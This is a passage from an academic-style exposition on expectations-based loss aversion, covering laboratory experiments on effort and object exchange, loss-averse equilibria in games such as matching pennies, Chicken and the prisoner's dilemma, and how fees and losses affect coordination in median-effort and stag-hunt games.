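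To tell these apart, they ran two experiments, each with two stages. The first stage measured how each person weighed gains and losses, and the second changed their expectations. The predictions for both experiments set η to 1 and used choice-acclimating equilibrium.

In the effort experiment, 500 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Ten rates were certain, such as 20 cents a row, and 20 were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. A subject with λ = 2 should treat that uncertain rate like a certain 15 cents, because working more widens the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. A gain-seeker with λ = 0.5 should treat it like a certain 22.5 cents, and work more than she would for a certain 20.

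Campos-Mercade and colleagues could estimate λ for 453 subjects, of whom 70.6% were loss-averse and 29.4% gain-seeking. The average λ was 1.65, which corresponds to an observed ratio of about 1.3. For half the subjects, though, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a λ of 1, while 39% were clearly loss-averse and 11% clearly gain-seeking.

In the second stage, each subject had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row and a 50% chance of a payment that didn't depend on her work. In the low condition, the 50% chance of this payment was split into a 45% chance of $0 and a 5% chance of $20. In the high condition, it was split into a 5% chance of $0 and a 45% chance of $20. The table shows what another row should be worth to her if her earnings are below $20.

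| λ | Low condition | High condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents |

A loss-averse subject works more when she is likely to get $20, so that her own earnings are less disappointing by comparison. If she is likely to get nothing, she works less so that she has less to lose. A gain-seeking subject does the reverse because she enjoys a possible gain more than she fears an equal loss.

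On average, subjects chose about 30% more work in the high condition (a difference of 0.26 in logarithms). The effect was larger for people with a higher λ, as predicted.

The exchange experiment used 1,024 subjects in Bonn. In the first stage, each subject found one of two objects in her cubicle, such as a USB stick or a set of erasable pens. She rated how much she liked and wanted each object, and said which she would keep if she had to choose. Subjects tended to prefer whichever object they had, and 57% said they would keep it. Campos-Mercade and colleagues took an unusually strong preference for the assigned object as a sign of loss aversion. They classified 76% as loss-averse and 24% as gain-seeking.

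A strong preference for a USB stick could mean only that someone likes USB sticks, so the second stage used different objects. People who had started with the stick or the pens moved on to a picnic mat and a thermos, and everyone else did the reverse. Some subjects got an ordinary offer to exchange their new object. The rest knew they had a 50% chance of having to exchange it whatever they chose. If they tried to keep it, they faced a coin flip between the two objects, but if they agreed to exchange it, they would get the other one for certain. Loss-averse people dislike the coin flip, so they should be more willing to exchange than with an ordinary offer, while gain-seekers like it and should be less willing.

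The threat of a forced exchange had an average effect of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.03. In an earlier experiment, this would have counted as strong evidence against the theory. But the average concealed large differences. These are the shares of subjects who would choose to exchange according to Campos-Mercade and colleagues' fitted model:

| λ | Ordinary offer | 50% chance of forced exchange |
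|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 44% |

The groups' reactions can cancel even if one group is larger. If three-quarters of subjects become 5 percentage points more willing to exchange and the other quarter become 15 points less willing, the average doesn't change.

The people who were most reluctant to exchange when they got an ordinary offer were the most willing when they might have to exchange anyway. This pattern is hard to explain without expectations, because someone who simply likes to keep what she has should be reluctant in both conditions.

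### What the theory still gets wrong

Gain-seekers showed the predicted negative response only in the exchange experiment. In the effort experiment, they worked slightly more in the high condition, although the theory predicts they would work less. Imprecise estimates may partly explain this, since some people with an estimated λ below 1 were probably loss-averse. But if expectations affect everyone as the theory describes, we would still expect true gain-seekers to lower the group's average.

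The effect was also smaller than predicted. At the average responsiveness of effort to pay in the experiment, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 should increase the log difference between the two conditions by about 0.65, but the estimated increase was only about 0.15. Measurement error would shrink the estimate, and so would a reference point that depended partly on the status quo. Such a reference point could explain why loss-averse subjects reacted less than predicted, but not why gain-seekers reacted in the wrong direction.

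In the exchange experiment, subjects' reaction to the chance of a forced exchange should have changed direction at a λ of 1, but it changed at about 1.5. Many mildly loss-averse subjects therefore reacted like gain-seekers. More loss-averse subjects were also less willing to accept the ordinary offer, although in a choice-acclimating equilibrium loss aversion shouldn't affect a choice between two certain objects. Personal equilibrium allows for this, because a person who expects to keep her object feels its loss if she changes her mind. Even so, λ and the chance of a forced exchange together explained only about 2% of the variation in who chose to exchange.

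Differences between people may not explain the earlier conflicts either. Ericson and Fuster's experiments were equivalent in theory to Heffetz and List's, so a similar mix of loss-averse and gain-seeking subjects should have produced similar averages. Small samples or differences in how fully subjects absorbed their expectations could still explain the different results.

Researchers also can't easily measure λ in one setting and use it in another. Campos-Mercade and colleagues gave the subjects in the effort experiment a set of ordinary gambles and classified 28% as gain-seeking, close to the share they had found from effort, but these were often different people. The correlation between the two measures of λ was only 0.09, and the gamble measure didn't predict how a subject's effort would respond to a change in expectations.

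## What happens to equilibrium when players are loss averse?

If loss-averse players' reference points depend on their expectations, then in equilibrium those reference points must be consistent with the players' strategies. When players face risk, the result depends on how the reference points adjust, and some models may have no equilibrium.

### Why pure equilibria survive

Dato and colleagues found that loss aversion does not change a game's pure equilibria, in which no player randomizes, if nothing else is left to chance. When payoffs are in a single good such as money, this holds whether players' expectations are fixed before they act or adjust to what they choose.

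Suppose a player's expectations are fixed, and she expects to play her best response. She knows exactly what she will get. No other strategy pays more, and one that pays less would also feel like a loss, so she carries out her plan. If she had expected to play anything worse, switching to a best response would bring her more money and a feeling of gain, so she wouldn't carry out that plan.

If a loss-averse player's expectations adjust to her choice, she gets exactly what she expects from any pure strategy. She feels no gains or losses, so she ranks these strategies by their material payoffs, as a standard player would. Randomizing can't help, because it only averages those payoffs and adds possible losses.

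The result for fixed expectations can fail when payoffs involve more than one good. Suppose two neighbours can each pay 10 towards a shared garden, and each payment makes the garden worth 8 more to both of them. A standard player won't pay, whatever the other does. But suppose both neighbours have η = 1 and λ = 3, expected to pay, and weigh gains and losses in money and the garden separately. Backing out would save either of them 10, which counts as 20, but lose them 8 in garden value, which counts as 32, so both pay. If neither had expected to pay, neither would. Dato and colleagues show that, with strong enough loss aversion, players can stick to any combination of pure strategies in which every deviation leaves the player who deviates worse off in at least one good.

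### Shalev's loss-aversion equilibrium

In Shalev's loss-aversion equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response given the players' reference points, and each player's reference point equals the value of what she expects to get. Shalev calls it myopic if players evaluate everything before the game starts and keep their reference points fixed when they consider deviating.

A myopic equilibrium exists in every finite game. Any combination of strategies and reference points determines each player's best responses and the values they give her, which produces a new combination of strategies and reference points. The values change smoothly with the reference points, and a player who is indifferent between two strategies will accept any mixture of them. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some combination stays the same under this process.

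In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose winning pays 1 and losing pays 0. Each player still chooses heads half the time, because both choices then give the same chance of winning. But losing now hurts. With kinked utility, the value r of playing satisfies

r = ½ × 1 + ½ × [0 − (λ − 1)r], which gives r = 1/(1 + λ).

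Playing the game is worth ½ to a player without loss aversion and ⅓ to a player whose λ is 2. This difference would change behaviour if the player had an alternative to playing. For example, a standard player would refuse a sure 0.4 instead of playing, but a player with λ above 1.5 would take it.

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

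| | He chooses boxing | He chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses boxing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both pure equilibria remain, but the mixed one changes. Let q be the probability that he chooses boxing, and r her reference point. With λ = 2, boxing is worth 2q − (1 − q)r to her and ballet is worth (1 − q) − qr. In the mixed equilibrium, both must equal r, which gives q ≈ 0.372 and r ≈ 0.457, compared with ⅓ and ⅔ without loss aversion. When q is ⅓, boxing gives her a one-third chance of 2 and ballet a two-thirds chance of 1. The average payoffs are equal but boxing is riskier, so he has to choose it more often to keep her indifferent.

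Her mixture depends on his λ, not hers. If he isn't loss-averse, she still chooses boxing two-thirds of the time, and her average material payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.71. The fall in r therefore comes entirely from the pain of losing.

In the stag hunt, a player is willing to mix only if she values both options equally, so she must value the game at 50, her payoff from Safe. Under Shalev's rule, her reference point is therefore 50, and the earlier threshold of 73% is the mixed equilibrium when λ is 2.

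### Can loss aversion help a player?

Shalev gives a three-player example in which becoming more loss-averse raises a player's payoff. The woman has the same payoffs as in the battle of the sexes, but the man now wants to avoid her. He gets 0 if they meet, 1 if he is alone at the ballet and 2 if he is alone at the boxing. A third player chooses between a sure 0.45 and a gamble that pays 1 if the man goes to the ballet and 0 otherwise. If the third player takes the sure amount, all the woman's payoffs double.

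When everyone has a λ of 2, the man chooses boxing 37.2% of the time. The gamble is worth 0.457 to the third player, who takes it, and the game is also worth 0.457 to the woman. If the woman's λ rises to 3, the man must choose boxing 38.6% of the time to keep her indifferent. The gamble is then worth only 0.443 to the third player, who takes the sure 0.45 instead. That choice doubles the woman's payoffs, so the game is now worth 0.693 to her.

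Driesen and colleagues object that it is unclear how to interpret such comparisons, because they compare the payoffs of people with different utility functions. The objection is fair in general, but here her average material payoff also doubles, from about 0.70 to 1.43. The gain depends on the third player starting out close to indifferent. Shalev points out that lowering some of a standard player's payoffs can help her in the same way.

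Driesen and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only what one player believes about the other. Suppose she and he play the game above without the third player. Neither is loss-averse, but he wrongly thinks she has a λ of 2. He therefore chooses boxing 37.2% of the time instead of 33.3%. She continues to choose it two-thirds of the time, and her average payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.71. If his payoffs were such that she chose boxing less than a third of the time, his mistake would lower her average payoff instead. This assumes she doesn't adjust to his mistake. If she noticed it, she could choose boxing every time and get 0.74.

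### Other reference points

Driesen and colleagues propose two more cautious rules for setting reference points. Under the maximin rule, a player finds the worst payoff that each of her strategies could give her against any strategy her opponent might play, and uses the best of these worst payoffs as her reference point.

This reference point can jump when he stops using a strategy, and then there may be no equilibrium. Driesen and colleagues show this with a game in which each player has three strategies. These are her payoffs:

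| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | −1 |

If he might play any column, her reference point is 0. If he never plays Right, it is 4, because she can be sure of 4 by playing Bottom. Suppose her λ is 2 and he isn't loss-averse. With his payoffs in the example, a reference point of 0 leads to an equilibrium in which he never plays Right, which would make her reference point 4. But a reference point of 4 leads to an equilibrium in which he plays all three columns, which would make it 0. So this game has no maximin equilibrium, though one always exists when either player has only two strategies.

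The other rule uses her safety level, the highest value she can guarantee herself with any strategy or mixture of strategies. She calculates this value with losses already given their extra weight. The safety level doesn't depend on what he does in equilibrium, so each player always has exactly one, and an equilibrium always exists. But this also means she ignores what she knows about him. Her safety level may even depend on a strategy he would never use because another always gives him a higher payoff. Driesen and colleagues suggest removing such strategies before calculating the safety level.

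### When reference points change during a game

In a game with several stages, a player's reference point may change as she learns what has happened. Shalev's non-myopic equilibrium requires her plan to be the best one at every point she might reach, with her reference point updated each time. This requirement makes no difference if each player decides only once, before learning anything, but in longer games a non-myopic equilibrium may not exist, even with only one player.

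In Shalev's example, a woman with λ = 2 can take a job worth 8 or go to business school, where she has an even chance of failing and getting 0. If she graduates, she can take a job worth 21 or try for a PhD, which gives her an even chance of 40 or 10.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Take the first job | 8 |
| Business school, then the job worth 21 | 7 |
| Business school, then the PhD | 8.33 |

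She therefore enrols planning to do the PhD. But once she has graduated, the PhD is worth 20 to her and the job 21, so she now prefers the job. Her original plan included a large chance of getting 0, which kept her reference point below 10, so ending up with 10 would not have felt like a loss. After she graduates, her reference point for the PhD rises to 20, and getting 10 would feel like a loss.

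No plan is best at both points. If she foresees that she will take the job worth 21, business school is worth only 7 to her, so she is better off taking the first job. A myopic player would enrol and go on to the PhD, because her reference point doesn't change when she graduates. The predictions therefore depend on how fast reference points adjust compared with the length of the game.

### Chicken with fixed expectations

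Dato and colleagues extend Kőszegi and Rabin's theory to games. In a personal Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a personal equilibrium given what the others do. In a choice-acclimating Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one for someone whose expectations will adjust to it.

They illustrate both with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends.

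| | He goes straight | He swerves |
|---|---|---|
| She goes straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| She swerves | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The pure equilibria have one driver going straight and the other swerving. In the standard mixed equilibrium, each goes straight half the time.

Suppose both drivers have η = 1 and λ = 3, with fixed expectations. Let b be the chance that he goes straight and a the chance that she expected to go straight herself. Adding up all the comparisons in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, the advantage to her of going straight over swerving is

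2 − 6b + 2a(1 − 2b + 2b²).

The advantage rises with a, so the more she expected to go straight, the more she wants to. Suppose b is 40%. If she expected to swerve, swerving is better by 0.40. If she expected to go straight, going straight is better by 0.64, because she has become attached to the idea of winning. She can carry out either plan. But if she planned to randomize, she would generally prefer one of the two strategies and abandon the plan. She is indifferent, and so willing to randomize as planned, only if she expected to go straight with a probability of about 38.5%.

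Dato and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Unlike a standard player, a loss-averse player with fixed expectations has at most one credible mixture over a given set of strategies. The proof assumes that no strategy in the set gives the same chances of each outcome as some combination of the others.

A loss-averse player is also willing to mix in a wider range of situations. A standard driver randomizes only if b is exactly 50%. The loss-averse driver here has a credible mixture for any b between a third and a half, because a change in her expectations can make up for a change in his behaviour. When b is 45%, for example, she is indifferent if she expected to go straight 69% of the time. Oddly, the more likely he is to go straight, the more often her credible mixture has her going straight too. Going straight becomes less attractive to her, so she has to be more attached to it to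 remain indifferent.

In the mixed equilibrium, a and b are equal, and the formula gives about 40%. The drivers go straight less often than standard players because going straight is riskier. If b were 50%, both strategies would have an average payoff of 1.5, but going straight would give 0 or 3 and swerving 1 or 2. Each driver needs a higher average payoff from going straight to accept the extra risk, so the other has to swerve more often.

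### Chicken when expectations adjust

If expectations adjust to the choice, only the net loss weight δ matters, and it is 2 for these drivers. When the other driver goes straight with probability b, going straight for certain is worth 3(1 − b) − 6b(1 − b) to a driver, and swerving for certain is worth 2 − b − 2b(1 − b). Both are worth 1.50 when b is about 19%, but tossing a coin between them is worth only 1.15.

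The coin toss leaves her average material payoff midway between those of the two strategies, but it creates new comparisons. If she goes straight and crashes, she has lost the 1 or 2 she might have got by swerving as well as the 3 she might have won. Dato and colleagues prove that the expected difference between draws from two different lotteries is greater than the expected difference between two draws from the same lottery, averaged over the two lotteries. Mixing therefore increases the expected difference between what she gets and what she might have got, which increases her expected loss. In the 2017 version, they write that utility is convex in the mixing probabilities, so her best choice is to play one strategy with certainty.

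This leaves Chicken with only its two pure equilibria. The player swerves if b is between 19% and 50%, even though going straight would give her a higher average payoff.

Loss-averse players will still randomize between strategies with identical consequences. In matching pennies, heads and tails give the same chance of winning if the opponent chooses each half the time, so choosing at random adds no risk and the usual equilibrium still holds.

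### Games without an equilibrium

A small change to matching pennies removes that equilibrium. Suppose she wants to match, and gets 2 for matching on heads but only 1 for matching on tails. He still gets 1 when the coins differ. This game has no pure equilibrium, and no mixed one when expectations adjust. Heads might win her 2 and tails might win her 1, so the two choices never have identical consequences and she won't randomize. If she plays a pure strategy, he responds with a pure strategy, and she then wants to change hers.

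Dato and colleagues describe two ways to restore an equilibrium by reinterpreting what a mixture means. In one, every player chooses a definite strategy, and the probabilities describe what others believe about that choice. In the other, each player comes from a large population whose members choose different pure strategies. No individual randomizes under either interpretation, so an unwillingness to randomize doesn't matter. If players are indifferent between two pure strategies, others can reasonably expect any mixture of them.

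Suppose δ is 1 in the changed version of matching pennies. If a share q of his population chooses heads, heads is worth 2q² to her and tails is worth (1 − q)². These are equal when q is about 41%, compared with 33% for standard players. Half of her population chooses heads, which keeps his population indifferent.

Chicken also regains a third equilibrium, in which 19% of each population goes straight. The predictions for the same drivers are now quite different:

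| Assumption about the drivers | Share going straight in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|
| No loss aversion | 50% |
| Fixed expectations | 40% |
| Adjusting expectations, each driver randomizes | No mixed equilibrium |
| Adjusting expectations, populations of drivers | 19% |

The population interpretation is often reasonable for laboratory games, because researchers usually match many subjects and report the share who choose each strategy. It is less convincing when the same two firms or governments face each other.

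With fixed expectations, every finite game has a personal Nash equilibrium. Dato and colleagues' 2015 draft proves this for two players with two strategies each and leaves the general case open, because the set of plans a player can carry out has gaps. Kakutani's theorem covers the general case if we keep expectations separate from actions. For any given expectations, a player's utility is linear in the probabilities with which she actually plays her strategies, so her best actions include every mixture of the ones she likes equally, as the theorem requires.

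There may still be no equilibrium in which everyone follows their preferred plan. In a slightly asymmetric version of matching pennies, the only personal Nash equilibrium is mixed. But each player could also carry out either pure strategy, and at least one would make her better off than mixing. So Kőszegi and Rabin's rule for choosing between plans, which works well for one person, can rule out every equilibrium of a game.

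### When is a dominant strategy safe?

A strategy is dominant if its payoff is at least as high as any other strategy's in every situation, and higher in some. Standard players always use a dominant strategy if they have one, and so do loss-averse players with fixed expectations. If a player expected to use her dominant strategy, switching away from it would lower her payoff in some situations and never raise it. If she expected to use any other strategy, switching to the dominant one would bring only gains or smaller losses.

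Dato and colleagues prove that a dominant strategy is still best if expectations adjust and δ is at most 1. Suppose one of a player's possible outcomes has probability p and improves by one unit. This adds p to her average material payoff. It may also widen the gap between this outcome and worse ones, which together have a probability of at most 1 − p. The wider gap lowers her utility by at most δp(1 − p), which is less than p when δ is at most 1, so the improvement always makes her better off. Switching from any other strategy to the dominant one amounts to a series of such improvements.

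This argument fails when δ is above 1. Suppose she can join a project or stay out. Joining pays 10 if he helps and 0.5 if he doesn't, while staying out pays nothing. She should join, because joining pays more whatever he does. But if δ is 2 and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will help, she won't. Joining pays 1.45 on average, but loss aversion reduces that value by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 9.5 = 1.71, where 9.5 is the gap between the two outcomes. Joining is therefore worth −0.26 to her, and she stays out to avoid the risk of disappointment.

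The problem arises only if she is uncertain about what he will do, since she would join if she knew. But ordinary loss aversion is enough to put δ above 1, so a modeller who assumes that expectations adjust can't also assume that dominance holds.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, study deferred acceptance, a procedure that assigns people to places such as schools based on how they rank them. In the standard theory, participants should rank their options honestly. In practice, many submit rankings that give up a small chance of a good outcome, even when the stakes are large. Dreyfuss and colleagues show that loss aversion can make this partly intentional. Someone who leaves out a school that would probably reject her avoids the disappointment of being rejected. But some participants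 may misunderstand the procedure, which would produce similar rankings.

### Adding probability weights

The models above leave out decision weights, the other main part of prospect theory, which people use in place of probabilities. Metzger and Rieger (2018) add them in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, where a player weights the probabilities of her opponents' strategies but not those of her own. In their model, an equilibrium always exists if the reference points are fixed or change smoothly with the players' strategies.

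An equilibrium may not exist if the reference point jumps. In one of Metzger and Rieger's examples, a person chooses between getting 1 and getting 2, and her reference point is 1 as long as there is any chance that she will take the 1. She wants that chance to be as small as possible, so that she almost always gets 2 and feels it as a gain. But if she removes the chance entirely, her reference point jumps to 2 and the gain disappears. Whatever small chance she picks, a smaller one would be better, so she has no best choice.

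Rindone, Greco and Di Gaetano take a different approach to two-player games where each player has two strategies. In *On prospects and games*, they find that dominant strategies remain dominant, but a game without one may have no equilibrium.

Metzger and Rieger mainly asked whether players would choose dominated strategies, which always pay less than some alternative. A known flaw of the 1979 version of prospect theory is that it exaggerates each small probability separately, so it can predict that a person will prefer a lottery over many amounts just below 100 to a sure 100. The 1992 version fixes this by ranking the outcomes and weighting the chance of doing at least as well, or as badly, as each one. Metzger and Rieger argue that the older version nevertheless works better for games.

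They use a game in which the player's payoffs are as follows:

| | He plays Left | He plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 |

Tossing a coin between Top and Bottom pays her 1.5 on average whatever he does, so it dominates Middle, which always pays 1. Suppose he plays Left half the time and her reference point is 0. In the 1979 version of prospect theory, the same weights apply to all three rows, so she prefers the coin toss if her value function has no curvature. In the 1992 version, the sure 1 from Middle gets full weight, while Top and Bottom each give her a 50% chance of 3. If she gives a 50% chance a weight of less than one third, she prefers Middle.

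The example is valid but needs extreme weights. Metzger and Rieger weight a 50% chance at about 20%, while Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply about 42%. At 42%, the coin toss is worth 1.26 and she still prefers it.

Loss aversion can have the same effect without any probability weights. In an example from Driesen and colleagues, the row player has three rows. The first pays 5 or 0, depending on the column player's choice, the second pays 0 or 5, and the third pays a sure 2. A coin toss between the first two pays 2.5 on average whatever the column player does. But with λ = 2 and a reference point of 2, the 0 counts as −2, so the coin toss is worth only 1.5 to the row player and she takes the sure 2. Ordinary risk aversion could lead to the same choice, so this weakness isn't specific to prospect theory.

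In a more surprising example from Metzger and Rieger's paper, a player chooses a strategy that always pays less than another pure strategy. Her reference point is 7. One strategy always pays 5, while the other pays 6 or 7 with equal probability. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weights on a gain and a loss needn't add up to 1, and here each is only 0.35. The higher-paying strategy is therefore worth 0.35 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 ≈ 4.6 to her, less than the 5 from the other.

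But this calculation gives a payoff of 5 a value of 5, even though it is a loss of 2. In prospect theory, the reference point normally has a value of zero and losses have negative values. Without loss aversion or curvature, the strategy that always pays 5 is then worth −2 and the better strategy about −0.35. With this convention, the 1992 version never ranks a strategy above one that pays more in every case. The example is therefore a reason to define the value function carefully, but little reason to return to the 1979 version.

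### Repeated games

When people play the same game many times, the previous round's payoff is a natural reference point. *Loss Aversion in Repeated Games* (Shalev, 1998) models a player who cares about her total payoff but also suffers whenever her payoff falls from one round to the next.

This can make cooperation possible where the standard theory rules it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect:

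| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players who are not loss averse and know which round is the last will defect in every round. They defect in the last round because they have nothing to gain by cooperating. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Shalev shows that if players care enough about falls in their payoffs, both can cooperate until the last round, then defect.

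How much players need to dislike falls in payoff to keep cooperating depends on their strategies. In Shalev's example, each player cooperates until the last round whatever the other does. One player could then defect from the start and get 5 instead of 4 in every round but the last, when her payoff would fall by 4 instead of 3. In a ten-round game, she would gain 9, so to deter her, the extra unit of fall would have to hurt as much as losing 9 units of payoff.

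Much weaker loss aversion is enough to sustain cooperation if each player threatens to defect for the rest of the game after any defection. A player's best time to defect is then the second-to-last round, when she gains 1 but makes the final fall one unit larger. She won't defect if that extra unit hurts at least as much as losing one unit of payoff. At that threshold, the observed ratio, which counts the payoff itself, is 2: a fall weighs twice as much as an equal rise. This threshold works for a game of any length. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, so loss aversion allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

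The risk of a later fall in payoff can also make early success unattractive. Suppose a player plays matching pennies twice, winning or losing 1 each time. If she wins the first round, she has an even chance of falling by 2 in the second, whereas if she loses it, she can't fall any further. With an observed ratio above 3, she would rather lose the first round. This seems implausible, and it partly reflects Shalev's simplifying assumption that a player's reference point moves all the way to her latest payoff after a single round.

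For games that never end, Shalev studies an extreme case in which players care only about falls in their payoffs. Any set of pure strategies that they repeat forever is an equilibrium, however low the payoffs, because nobody's payoff ever falls. Players punish someone by making her payoffs unstable, and the harshest punishment can include generous payoffs. In one example, a player's opponent can give her either an unpredictable 0 or 6, or a sure 4. He hurts her most by giving her the 4 after every 0, so that her payoff can fall in the round after that.

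## Do fees and losses change how people coordinate?

When a game has several equilibria, players have to guess which one the others expect. Cachon and Camerer found that when subjects had settled on a poor equilibrium, charging everyone the same fee to play led them to coordinate on a better one. The fee shouldn't have helped, because the same equilibria exist with or without it.

### Games with better and worse equilibria

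In the median-effort game, each of nine players chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's payoff depends on her own choice and on the median, the fifth-highest of the nine choices. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known version in 1991. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, list its payoffs, given here in cents:

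| Her choice | Median 7 | Median 6 | Median 5 | Median 4 | Median 3 | Median 2 | Median 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 115 | 90 | 55 | 10 | −45 | −110 |
| 6 | 125 | 120 | 105 | 80 | 45 | 0 | −55 |
| 5 | 110 | 115 | 110 | 95 | 70 | 35 | −10 |
| 4 | 85 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 65 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | −50 | −5 | 30 | 55 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

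In every column, the best choice is to match the median, so there are seven pure equilibria, one for each number everyone might choose. All the players would prefer the equilibrium at 7, but choosing 7 is costly if the others choose low numbers. The most cautious choice is 3, which pays at least 50 cents whatever the others choose. In the 1991 experiments, groups usually settled between 3 and 7, and the median in the first round was still the median in the last.

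In the minimum-effort game, a player's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group instead of the median. Everyone again gets $1.30 if all choose 7 and 70 cents if all choose 1. But if one person chooses 1, anyone who chose 7 gets only 10 cents. Van Huyck and colleagues found that groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the worst equilibrium. The stag hunt has the same structure, with two players and two effort levels.

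### Optional and compulsory fees

Suppose everyone pays $1 to play the median game. This takes 100 off every number in the table, so matching the median is still best and all seven equilibria remain. But the equilibria at 1, 2 and 3 now lose money, and the one at 4 only breaks even. Cachon and Camerer charged a fee that made subjects' initial equilibria lose money.

When the fee was optional, coordination improved. One possible reason is forward induction, in which players infer what someone will do next from her willingness to pay. If she pays $1 when she could have stayed out for free, she presumably hopes to earn more than $1. She can't do that by choosing 1, 2 or 3, so the others can expect her to choose at least 4. Since they have paid too, she can expect the same of them.

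An optional fee can also change who plays. People who expect a low median may stay out, leaving a more optimistic group. In 1993, Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned off the right to play, and according to Devetag and Ortmann, this eliminated coordination failure. The auction may have worked partly because it kept pessimistic players out.

Neither explanation works for a compulsory fee, because paying it reveals nothing about a player's plans and pessimists can't stay out. Cachon and Camerer found that coordination improved even when the fee was compulsory. They concluded that subjects were using loss avoidance, which means expecting others to avoid strategies that always lose money. Forward induction may still strengthen the effect of an optional fee, but it can't be the only cause.

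Rydval and Ortmann note that Cachon and Camerer described two versions of this rule. Players might avoid any choice that is certain to lose money, or any choice that would lose money if everyone made it. With a fee of $1, both versions rule out choices 1, 2 and 3. With a fee of $1.12, a choice of 5 loses 2 cents if everyone makes it but earns 3 cents if the median is 6, so only the second version rules it out.

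With a fee of $1, players still have to choose among the equilibria from 4 to 7. For 7 to be the only profitable one, the fee has to be at least $1.20, which leaves each player with 10 cents at most. A group that moved from 4 to 7 would earn 30 cents more per person before the fee but would be much worse off after paying it. The players benefit only if someone refunds most of the fee, and they may not see it as a loss if they know they will get the money back. Cachon and Camerer point out that if people follow loss avoidance, their mental accounting (how they group gains and losses) can affect what they do in a game.

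### The minimum-effort game

The effect was weaker when one person could spoil the outcome for everyone. Rydval and Ortmann report that in Cachon and Camerer's minimum-effort game, loss avoidance didn't improve coordination without forward induction. In their survey, however, Devetag and Ortmann write that it improved coordination in both games. The two accounts are compatible if the survey includes the results with an optional fee. Rydval and Ortmann's account is more specific and easier to reconcile with the payoffs.

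Suppose a player is in a group of nine, and each of the other eight is 90% likely to choose 7 and otherwise chooses 1. In the median game, she can be almost certain that the median will be 7 if she chooses 7. In the minimum game, the chance that all eight others choose 7 is only 43%, so choosing 7 pays an average of 62 cents before any fee, compared with 70 cents for choosing 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if she thinks each of the others is at least 92% likely to choose it. A compulsory fee might convince her that most people will avoid low choices, but that isn't enough to make 7 worthwhile in the minimum game.

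### Losses in the stag hunt

When Rydval and Ortmann subtracted 60 from every payoff in a two-player stag hunt, the share of players choosing Risky rose from 48% to 58%. The same students played both versions without learning what anyone else had chosen. About 19% switched from Safe to Risky, and 9% switched the other way. Some of this switching is probably noise, since about 12% switched in each direction between two versions that had no losses and differed only in the scale of the payoffs.

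Lowering the safe option's payoff had a much larger effect. When Safe paid 30 instead of 50 and the payoff table contained no losses, 80% of students chose Risky. Communication can also improve coordination more than a fee does. According to Devetag and Ortmann's survey, letting both players send messages before playing eliminated coordination failure in one stag hunt.

The losses in Rydval and Ortmann's experiment may not have felt fully real, because they gave students an initial endowment and paid only about 15% of pairs, for one randomly chosen game. Cachon and Camerer's results suggest that loss avoidance would be stronger without an endowment. But Rydval and Ortmann thought it unacceptable to make students risk their own money without letting them opt out, and an opt-out would have made forward induction possible again.

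In *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda had subjects play three versions of a stag hunt that differed only in payoff level. Differences in behaviour were hard to detect in the first round but grew over time, and the significant ones were in the direction that loss avoidance predicts.

Learning could explain why small differences grow. In Rydval and Ortmann's game, the share of students choosing Risky was just above the 57% threshold in the version with losses and below it in the original. If the students had kept playing and learned from their results, they would probably have drifted towards Risky in the version with losses and towards Safe in the original. The gap of 10 percentage points could then have become very large.

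### Removing possible losses

In the original median game, a player who chooses 7 could lose as much as $1.10, although no choice is certain to lose money. Loss-averse players might avoid 7 for this reason. Devetag and Ortmann (2010), in *Classic coordination failures revisited*, tested this by adding 130 to every number in the table above, which removed all the losses. They also varied the penalty for missing the median. Four groups of nine played each version for ten rounds.

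| Losses possible? | Penalty for missing the median | Median first choice | Group medians in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| No | Original | 5 | 5, 6, 5, 4 |
| Yes | About 30 per step | 5 | 5, 5, 6, 5 |
| No | About 5 per step | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 6 |

Removing the losses from the original game didn't help. First choices were slightly lower without them, but not significantly so. The test wasn't clean, though, because Devetag and Ortmann halved the exchange rate between points and euros in the version with 130 added, to keep the maximum earnings the same. Players in that version therefore also had half as much to gain by reaching 7 instead of 4. In addition, the groups that played the original game did better than groups in earlier experiments, which left less room for improvement.

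The penalty for missing the median seems to matter more than losses do. Neither the second nor the fourth version had any losses, but first choices were significantly higher in the fourth, where missing the median cost very little and 55% of players chose 7 in the first round.

### When losses make coordination worse

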